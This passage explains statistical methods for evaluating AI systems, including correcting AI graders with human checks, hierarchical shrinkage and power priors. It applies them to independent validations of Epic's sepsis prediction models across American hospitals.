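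Other methods address the same problem without a full Bayesian model. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer programs, proposes resampling the test results many times. Each resample draws scenarios at random, then settings within those scenarios, then runs within those settings. The spread of the resulting scores gives the confidence interval. Resampling only the runs makes the interval far too narrow, because it ignores the element of chance in which scenarios the testers chose.

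*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared HiBayES-style models with three simpler methods. On the agent tasks, the HiBayES-style models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a method that redraws whole groups of related results.

Stable estimates can still be wrong if an assumption is what makes them stable. In the coding and reasoning example, HiBayES initially assumes that domains differ little. Near 50% accuracy, it gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between domains is below 5 points. The real gap was 37 points, and thousands of questions were enough to override the assumption. With only 20 questions per domain, a standard deviation of 5 points would give each domain's own score a weight (Z) of only about 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues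 call such assumptions mildly informative and recommend checking what they imply before fitting the model.

When there are no comparable systems to borrow evidence from, a developer that trained its system on a modest dataset can create some by retraining on other random parts of the same data. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, tried this with 300 records of bicycle rentals. They trained a model on 80 records, tested it on the other 220, then repeated the split 40 times and shrank the first model's result towards the average of all the results. The typical error in the estimate of the model's performance fell by only about 6%. Retrained copies also share whatever is unusual about the original data, so they can't show how the system will do elsewhere.

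### Correcting an AI grader

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its chatbot's 10,000 answers contain an error. An AI grader flags 40% of the answers as containing one. People then check 100 answers chosen at random and find errors in 30%. The grader had flagged 36% of those 100.

Relying on the grader alone would give 40%, with a margin of error of only one point and no allowance for its mistakes. Relying on people alone would give 30%, with a margin of nine points. Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, uses both:

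estimate = human rate on checked items + L × (AI rate on all items − AI rate on checked items)

L is a tuning weight on the AI labels. With L = 1, the estimate is 30% + (40% − 36%), or 34%. This equals the grader's 40% minus the 6 points by which it overcounted on the checked answers. With L = 0.5, the estimate is 32%, and with L = 0, it is the human figure of 30%.

If the checked answers are a random sample, they include 36% flagged answers rather than 40% by chance, and they probably contain fewer errors than usual too. How far to raise the human figure depends on how much more often flagged answers contain errors than unflagged ones. Suppose people found errors in 28 of the 36 flagged answers and 2 of the 64 unflagged answers. The error rates are then 78% and 3%. The best L is the difference between them, about 0.75, which raises the estimate from 30% to 33%. Applying the two rates to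 all 10,000 answers gives the same result, since 78% of 4,000 plus 3% of 6,000 is 3,300.

For labels of any kind, the L that gives the smallest expected error is the correlation between human and AI labels times the standard deviation of the human labels, divided by the standard deviation of the AI labels. If the grader is useless, the correlation is zero and so is L. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this weight because the original method fixed L at 1, which can be worse than ignoring the grader if it is poor. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians had long used equivalent formulas, with census-style information in place of AI labels.

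### What the AI labels are worth

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human checks that the combined data are worth. With n checked items out of N, and a correlation r between human and AI labels:

effective sample size = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

The correlation in the chatbot example is 0.78. If we round it to 0.8, the 100 checks are as informative as 100 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.99), or about 273, checks, and the margin of error falls from nine points to about five and a half.

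| Correlation between human and AI labels | Worth of 100 checks, with 10,000 AI labels | Worth of 100 checks, with unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 273 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 939 | 1,026 |

Ten thousand AI labels are already almost as good as an infinite number, so a company that wants more precision has to improve the grader or pay for more human checks. The formula can also be rearranged to plan how many human labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that using an AI grader reduces the number needed to roughly 1 − r² of the original number, where r is the correlation between AI and human labels. For a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that an AI grader is worth using when r² is at least 0.4, a correlation of 0.63, and not worth using when r² is below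 0.2.

The correction can still be needed when the AI's scores correlate highly with a person's. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses artificial data, a student wants to know whether new style rules improve the feedback from an AI interview coach. An AI grader scores the feedback from 60 practice sessions, with and without the rules, and finds almost no difference. But the grader gives longer feedback higher scores, and the rules make the feedback shorter. On the 15 sessions that the student also grades by hand, the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the student's, where 1 is the maximum. After correction, the new rules come out ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

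Agreement on individual answers measures whether the grader can tell good answers from bad, but it can stay high even when the grader consistently favours one of the two versions being compared. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, uncorrected AI grades produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a consistent grader's ratings contain less random noise, so its bias is more easily mistaken for a real difference between the versions.

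### When the tuning weight is itself a guess

Testers have to estimate L from the same few checks. In the chatbot example, with 100 checks, L could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.9. With 20 checks, the range would be roughly 0.4 to 1.1.

*PPI++* described the tuned method as "essentially never worse than either baseline", meaning human labels alone or L fixed at 1. Mani and colleagues showed that this guarantee holds only when there are many human labels. For normally distributed data with n human labels and unlimited AI labels, estimating L multiplies the variance by (n − 2) / (n − 3), which adds 1% with 100 human labels and 14% with ten. The tuned estimate then beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 human labels, 0.24 with 20 and 0.35 with ten.

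A grader with a correlation of 0.8 passes easily, but a few checks aren't enough to measure how weak a weak grader is. With 20 checks, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily appear as anything from −0.3 to 0.6. The overseer then needs evidence from outside these checks that the grader is good enough, such as its record on similar material, which again raises the problem of choosing a comparison group.

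Using the same checks to choose L and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too narrow. Testers can split the checks in half, estimate L on each half, apply it to the other and average the results. This removes the bias, but each L is then estimated from half as many checks. With 20 checks, that raises the threshold for normal data from 0.24 to 0.35. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and the recommended minimum is 30 for each version being compared.

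If people and the grader agree on all 30 checked answers, the method treats the grader as perfect, though by the rule of three it could still be wrong up to 10% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the checks for each version, one where the grader raises a false alarm and one where it misses an error.

### Correcting many estimates at once

A company may want an error rate for each of 200 topics, with only a few human checks on each. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine the correction with shrinkage. They first correct the AI labels within each topic, using a separate L for each one. They then pull the corrected estimate towards the AI's uncorrected average for the same topic:

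final estimate = Z × corrected estimate + (1 − Z) × AI average, where Z = w / (w + variance of the corrected estimate)

The correction for the grader's bias is noisy because it rests on a few checks, while the AI average is based on many items and has almost no noise. Moving the corrected figure back towards the AI average therefore reduces noise but brings back some bias, which is worthwhile if the grader is usually close to the truth. The number w represents how far AI averages tend to be from the truth, and is the same for all topics. Li and Ignatiadis choose the w that gives the smallest estimated total error, using a formula that is right on average even though the true values are unknown.

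Suppose the chatbot answers above are one topic among many. The corrected estimate for this topic is 33%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the AI average is 40%. How much to trust the AI grader here depends on how accurate it is on the other topics. If AI averages are typically 6 points off, Z is 0.82 and the final estimate is about 34%. If they are typically only 2 points off, Z is 0.34 and the final estimate is about 38%.

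Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on average star ratings for 200 products in Amazon food reviews, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of images. They kept the human labels for a fifth of the items in each group and hid the rest. For the reviews, they used one AI model as it came and a version trained further on reviews of other products. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, from the February 2025 draft:

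| Method | Reviews, original AI model | Reviews, further-trained AI model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| AI average only | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Correction with tuned L | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Correction, then shrinkage to the AI average | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| Share of groups where the last method beat human labels | 71% | 81% | 67% |

With the further-trained model, the typical error fell from about 0.16 stars to 0.06. That model's uncorrected average was already good, and correcting it without shrinkage made it worse by adding noise. With the other two AI models, the uncorrected average was worse than using human labels alone. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of model they have gains most from a method that adapts to both. Shrinking towards the AI average also did better than shrinking every group towards a common mean, especially with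 the further-trained model, where the errors were 3.3 and 6.3 respectively.

Even so, the estimates for between a fifth and a third of the products and galaxy groups were no better than those from human labels alone, just as some of the batters' estimates did not improve.

### AI output as a prior

Sean O'Hagan and Veronika Ročková of the University of Chicago use AI labels to form a starting belief, then revise it with human labels. Chicago Booth's *The ‘Professor of Uncertainty’ on AI* compares the human labels to eyewitnesses and the AI labels to informants of doubtful reliability. Their statistical model, a Dirichlet process prior, lets the starting belief take any shape, not just a bell curve.

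For a simple rate, the method amounts to adding the AI labels as extra cases at a reduced weight, as the first example in this subject did with comparable systems. If the grader's 10,000 labels in the chatbot example count as 50 cases in total, they contribute 20 errors. Adding the 30 errors in the 100 human checks gives 50 out of 150, or 33%. This is close to the prediction-powered answer, but the Bayesian method never measures the grader's bias on the checked items, so it keeps part of the 6-point overcount until enough human labels dilute it. Its advantage is that it gives a probability for each possible answer.

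The result depends on how much weight the AI labels get. O'Hagan and Ročková choose the largest weight at which the 90% intervals still contain the right answer about 90% of the time. On galaxy images, they combined fewer than 1,000 human labels with 15,000 from an AI model and nearly halved the width of the interval for the share of spirals, without making it less reliable. Halving an interval's width normally takes four times as many labels, so the 15,000 AI labels were worth at most about 3,000 human ones.

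A second test used about 150 skin cases diagnosed by dermatologists and 220 predictions from ChatGPT. Giving the AI a moderate weight raised diagnostic accuracy by 5 percentage points over the dermatologists' labels alone, but accuracy fell when the weight was too high. The human labels are also needed to choose the weight, so a very small set leaves that choice uncertain, just as it does with L.

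### Which items people check

All these methods assume that the checked items are a random sample of the items that matter. Arawjo calls random selection "not optional", and Mani and colleagues make the same assumption in their proofs. Staff can easily break this assumption by checking the answers that customers complained about, the ones that are quickest to read or the ones in a language they know.

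Suppose half of the 10,000 chatbot answers are in English and the checkers read only English. In English, the grader flags 36% and the true error rate is 30%, as before. In the other languages, it flags 44% but the true rate is 54%, because it misses many errors. The true error rate overall is then 42%. Prediction-powered inference still gives 33%, with a margin of about five and a half points, which is further from the true rate than the grader's uncorrected 40%.

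The remedy is to draw the sample at random from all 10,000 answers, with a set number from each language. Estimates by topic require checks in every topic, and comparing two versions of a system requires checks for both. The checked answers must also be separate from any the developer used to improve the grader. Otherwise the grader will do better on the checked answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

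Shrinkage across topics also assumes that the topics are exchangeable. If testers already know that the model handles legal questions differently from the others, they should build that difference into the prediction or estimate legal questions separately.

Even a random sample represents only the collection it came from. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that pooled estimates allow more confident conclusions about real-world use, but that is fair only when real tasks resemble the tested ones. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot misleads its patients should draw the 100 answers from its own patients' conversations, and draw a new sample when the patients or the chatbot change.

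## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

A hospital that buys an AI system may get a long validation record with it, but the record usually comes from other hospitals. Sepsis alerts are the best-documented example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released a model that monitors patients' records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

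The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, from three sites. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

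### What an alert was worth in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases.

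The model alerted on 33% of the hospitalisations with sepsis and 17% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The chance of sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12% with an alert and 5.4% without one.

Epic's figures implied a more useful alert. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, and the false-alarm rate is the same 17%, an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 implies an 18% to 21% chance of sepsis after an alert. Under the five-to-one ratio of harms in the earlier screening example, following up is worthwhile when that chance is above 17%. An overseer who trusted Epic's figures would therefore have followed up every alert, while one who knew the Michigan figures would have followed up none. A missed case of sepsis may well be more than five times as bad as a needless check, but at Michigan's 12% it would have to be at least seven times as bad to justify following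 up.

The two sets of figures differ partly because they measure different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

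Epic objected that the study's researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The model missed two-thirds of the cases at the chosen threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The threshold was 6, the same one the hospital used, and was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

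### Alerts that followed the doctors' suspicions

An alert helps only if the doctor learns something new from it. In the 2021 study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Kamran and colleagues looked into this with 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time cutting off the scores at an earlier point in the patient's stay:

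| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | Chance of sepsis after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics among its inputs, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that the data the model relies on "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

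The 0.47 may understate the model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and patients without sepsis had far longer to reach a high score. They typically stayed for more than three days, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. The model also had less information early in a stay. Still, the chance of sepsis after an early alert was 5%, about the same as for any patient, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

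Leakage can lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice when combining an alert with their own judgement. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture, and an alert follows. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises the chance to 45%. But if the model gave the alert because of the order, the alert only repeats the doctor's suspicion, and the chance is still 30%. An overseer needs the likelihood ratio among patients who already look equally worrying to the doctor, which a validation that ignores timing does not measure.

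### Pooling eleven hospitals

By 2026, three studies had published results for 11 sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined these results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got an AUROC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, lies entirely below Epic's range.

They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which is partial pooling with hospitals in place of employers or test topics. It assumes that the model has a different true AUROC at each hospital:

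observed AUROC = group mean + real difference at that hospital + luck

Each hospital's result gets a weight of 1 / (t² + s²) in the group mean, where t² is the variance of the real differences between hospitals and s² is the variance that chance adds to that hospital's result. Here s² is tiny compared with t², so the weights are nearly equal. A hospital with 233,875 hospitalisations counts hardly more than one with 33,958, just as the AI system with 2,000 cases did not overwhelm the one with 20.

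Patel and colleagues put the heterogeneity, I², at 99.7%. I² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance, roughly t² / (t² + s²), so it is also the credibility factor of a typical site in the analysis. A factor this high gives those hospitals almost no reason to shrink their own results towards the mean. But I² does not measure how far apart hospitals are. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, warn that it can mislead when the studies are large, because even small real differences then exceed the variation due to chance.

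The 11 AUROCs range from 0.54 to 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.063. Almost none of that variation is due to chance.

### What the next hospital should expect

The confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 is about the average hospital. With enough hospitals it would shrink almost to a point, however much they differed. A hospital that has not yet tested the model needs the prediction interval, which covers the range where its own true AUROC is likely to fall:

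prediction interval = group mean ± 2.26 × √(spread² + standard error of the mean²)

= 0.65 ± 2.26 × √(0.063² + 0.019²)

≈ 0.50 to 0.80

The multiplier of 2.26 gives 95% coverage with 11 sites. That interval ranges from useless to fairly good performance. Riley and colleagues found a similar gap for QRISK2, a British model of heart disease risk. Across 364 general practices, its average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833 and a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88.

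Now suppose a hospital runs Epic's model on 500 of its own hospitalisations, 33 of them with sepsis, and gets an AUROC of 0.75. With so few cases the standard error is about 0.05. Using the spread between the published sites:

Z = 0.063² / (0.063² + 0.05²) = 0.61

estimated AUROC = 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.65 = 0.71

If the hospital mistook the standard error of the mean, 0.019, for the spread between hospitals, Z would fall to 0.13 and the estimate to 0.66, and the hospital would disregard most of what it had learned about its own patients.

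The hospital can also choose a closer comparison group. Nine of the 11 sites belonged to one network. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, within that network the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. The two hospitals where 12% of hospitalisations involved sepsis had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. The other seven, with rates of 4% to 8%, averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.042.

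With that smaller spread, Z is 0.41. If our hospital has a sepsis rate of 5%, its estimate is still 0.71, because the higher group mean makes up for the lower Z. If its rate is 12% and the spread is the same, the group mean is 0.55 and the estimate falls to 0.63. Two hospitals with the same test result should therefore expect different performance if their sepsis rates differ, which they could have known before testing.

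The eleven results also provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would, because nine came from one network and the other two from the same Michigan centre in overlapping periods. The prediction interval is therefore based on two institutions, and it has already proved too narrow. The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when researchers later ran it alongside its replacement at four health systems. Those tests used another definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who went home the same day, who are easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

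A hospital considering a model that nobody has checked independently could instead look at the vendor's record. Patel and colleagues also pooled results for four of Epic's other models:

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
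| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

If we take the midpoint of Epic's range for sepsis, performance fell by 0.09 on average, with individual falls ranging from 0.01 to 0.15. A buyer of a sixth model could reasonably subtract 0.09 from Epic's figure as a starting estimate and expect to be wrong by several hundredths either way. The true falls may be larger, since researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

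### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. A hospital can train it further on its own past patients, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for this. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. An overseer who had taken off the usual 0.09 would have underrated it. It also beat the first version at every site. The table compares the four systems at whichever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

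| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sepsis after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 15 | 20% |

An alert was three times as strong a sign of sepsis at MetroHealth as in Oregon, but it was less likely to be right at MetroHealth because sepsis was less than a third as common there. A hospital also could not have used another's alert threshold. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

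The new model depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. However, in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who reviewed eight real cases would, on average, have started antibiotics seven hours before the official onset of sepsis. The median alert came later, 1.9 hours before onset at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth.

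The record also leaves out some difficult cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients whose blood count is not yet back, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their blood count was back. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the share of cases the model caught falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%, depending on the site.

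The definition of sepsis can change the result as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the one common in research and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules. The 0.89 figure included many people who went home the same day. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC with the same definition was 0.75. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should use the 0.75 figure.

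### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can alert staff each time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine by patient and by prediction. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

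The per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy because it uses knowledge of the outcome. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to have shorter stays, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

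Tufts used the new model without local training, yet its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was in the middle of the range for the four health systems that had trained the model locally. This is a single result based on a slightly different definition of sepsis, but it suggests that the better model may explain more of the improvement than local training does. Wong and colleagues could not separate the two effects because all their sites had trained the model before turning it on.

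### Duke's Sepsis Watch

A model can also perform well at new hospitals without being retrained. Duke University Hospital developed Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, where staff from several disciplines designed the workflow around it, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, then tested the model at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 encounters, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

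The four results lie within 0.054 of each other, while those for Epic's first model spanned 0.18. The prediction interval for a fifth department at Summa Health would be narrow, and a small local test there would add little. But the four departments share an owner and probably many procedures, so they give a hospital elsewhere little more evidence than a single site would.

Sepsis Watch was also tested in an easy setting, the community emergency department. Epic's second model had an AUROC of 0.90 for scores in the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Despite Sepsis Watch's high AUROC at Summa Health, only about 18% to 25% of its alerts there would have been right, averaged over all possible thresholds. Its success is good evidence for using it in another community emergency department, but little evidence of how it would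 do on a cancer ward.

### Local checks and recalibration

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that no number of successful tests can settle whether a model works, because patients and the ways staff measure and record things differ between hospitals and change over time. In one of their examples, a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, weight and other traits, and whose scans were done on similar machines with similar urgency. The model had apparently learned little about bones and a lot about how hospitals handle suspected fractures, much as Epic's first model had learned from doctors' orders.

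They recommend a local test before use and regular checks afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, such a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the outcome. At Michigan's sepsis rate in 2019, 100 cases meant about 1,500 hospitalisations, which the centre had in under two weeks. The standard error of the AUROC would then be about 0.03, and Z would be 0.83. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to hide the scores from staff during such a test, so that the alerts cannot influence who gets a diagnosis.

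A local test also shows whether the predicted risks are right on average, which the AUROC does not measure. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, kept an AUROC of about 0.8 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. But by the end of that period it predicted an average death rate of 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. The usual remedy is recalibration, which in its simplest form multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. For EuroSCORE that number would be about 0.35, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would get a corrected risk of 8%. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it could not have raised a sepsis model's AUROC of 0.63.

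In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to making this correction automatically. Suppose a model from hospital A predicts whether cancer will return, and its predictions are off at hospital B because the two grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading, the original model will soon be right there, and recalibrating it would make it wrong. If both grading methods are common, other hospitals need to know which version of the model suits theirs, and they can't learn that from a correction labelled "hospital B". Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can run its own study. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds.

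Small hospitals run short of data. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts readmission at one large urban hospital and two smaller ones in Tennessee. Under published guidelines, the smallest hospital needed 15,299 cases to recalibrate the model but had 905. Recalibrating with only local data brought the small hospitals' predictions closer to the truth on average but made them more erratic. Pooling data from all three hospitals gave almost the same correction as using the large hospital's data alone, because that hospital supplied about nine-tenths of the cases.

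A hospital can use the credibility formula to apply only part of a correction. Suppose a model predicts 20 cases of sepsis at a hospital and 30 occur, which suggests raising its predictions by 50%. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard error of about 1 / √30, or 0.18. If the same logarithm varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly what Riley and colleagues' results imply for a model of blood clots in the leg, then Z is 0.83 and the hospital should raise its predictions by about 40%. If the model had predicted 4 cases and 6 had occurred, Z would be 0.49 and the increase about 22%. Both results assume that the model's predictions are right on average across hospitals.

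Shrinkage limits the damage from a noisy correction, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to correct the model at all. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a useful model can make its own record look worse. If staff treat flagged patients early enough to prevent sepsis, those alerts will look like false alarms. A hospital that recalibrated automatically would then lower the scores of the patients the model was helping most.

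## Regulators' rules for evidence from another population

Drug regulators often have to judge a medicine for children when most of the evidence comes from adults. If they ignored the adult trials, companies would have to test the medicine on more children than necessary. But if adult data had the same weight as data from children, the adult results could decide the question before any child had taken the drug. An overseer must likewise decide how much weight to give an AI vendor's long validation record from elsewhere when the local check is short.

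### Counting outside cases at a discount

Suppose a vendor reports that its screening system was right in 90 of 100 cases elsewhere, and a local check finds it right in 12 of 20. Medical statisticians often use a power prior to combine such records, counting each outside case as a fraction *a* of a local case.

If the system's true accuracy is p, the chance of the vendor's result is proportional to p⁹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰. Statisticians call this the likelihood. Raising it to the power a multiplies both exponents by a, which gives the likelihood of 90a right answers and 10a wrong ones. The 100 outside cases therefore count as 100a. The calculation also needs a starting prior, meaning a belief about the accuracy before any data. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer:

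expected accuracy = (1 + 90a + 12) / (2 + 100a + 20)

| a | The vendor's 100 cases count as | Expected local accuracy | Chance of the condition after an alert (5% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 81% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 59% | 7% |

At the earlier threshold of about 17%, following up an alert requires a to be at least 0.41, so the overseer only needs to judge whether a is that high.

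An overseer who knows how much accuracy varies from place to place can calculate a. Let d be the standard deviation of the difference between accuracy elsewhere and local accuracy. The vendor's score on n cases then misses the local accuracy with a variance of d² + p × (1 − p) / n. Setting this equal to the variance of a score on a × n local cases gives:

a = 1 / (1 + n × d² / (p × (1 − p)))

For the vendor's 100 cases at 90%, a is 0.2 if d is 6 percentage points and 0.7 if d is 2 points. Under the formula, a should also fall as the outside record grows, because measuring accuracy more precisely elsewhere doesn't reduce the difference between the places. With a d of 6 points, outside cases can never be worth more than 25 local ones in total. If the vendor had 10,000 cases and the overseer kept a at 0.2, those cases would count as 2,000 local ones and the local check would hardly matter.

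### A discount that depends on agreement

A fixed value of a discounts the outside record by the same amount whether or not the two records agree. A system that was right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer out of 20 cases right only about once in 2,400 such checks, so a local score that low suggests that the local cases differ in some way. A robust mixture prior discounts the outside record more when the results conflict.

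The overseer starts with two possibilities. Perhaps the vendor's record applies locally, which the overseer considers 80% likely. Otherwise it reveals nothing about local accuracy, and the uniform prior is all there is to go on. If the record applies, the chance of exactly 12 right out of 20 is 0.168%. If it doesn't, every score from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance is 1 in 21, or 4.76%. Bayes' rule gives the new weight on the vendor's record:

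weight = (0.8 × 0.00168) / (0.8 × 0.00168 + 0.2 × 0.0476) ≈ 0.12

expected accuracy = 0.12 × 84% + 0.88 × 59% ≈ 62%

When the results agree, the same method uses almost all of the vendor's data:

| Local check | Final weight on the vendor's record | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate with a fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 96% | 89% | 88% |
| 15 out of 20 | 80% | 84% | 81% |
| 14 out of 20 | 60% | 79% | 79% |
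| 13 out of 20 | 33% | 71% | 76% |
| 12 out of 20 | 12% | 62% | 74% |

The drawback of the mixture estimate is that single cases affect it more. Going from 13 right to 12 lowers it by 9 points, but lowers the fixed-discount estimate by only 2. An overseer with a score in that range should make sure that staff judged the local cases correctly, since one misjudged case could change the decision.

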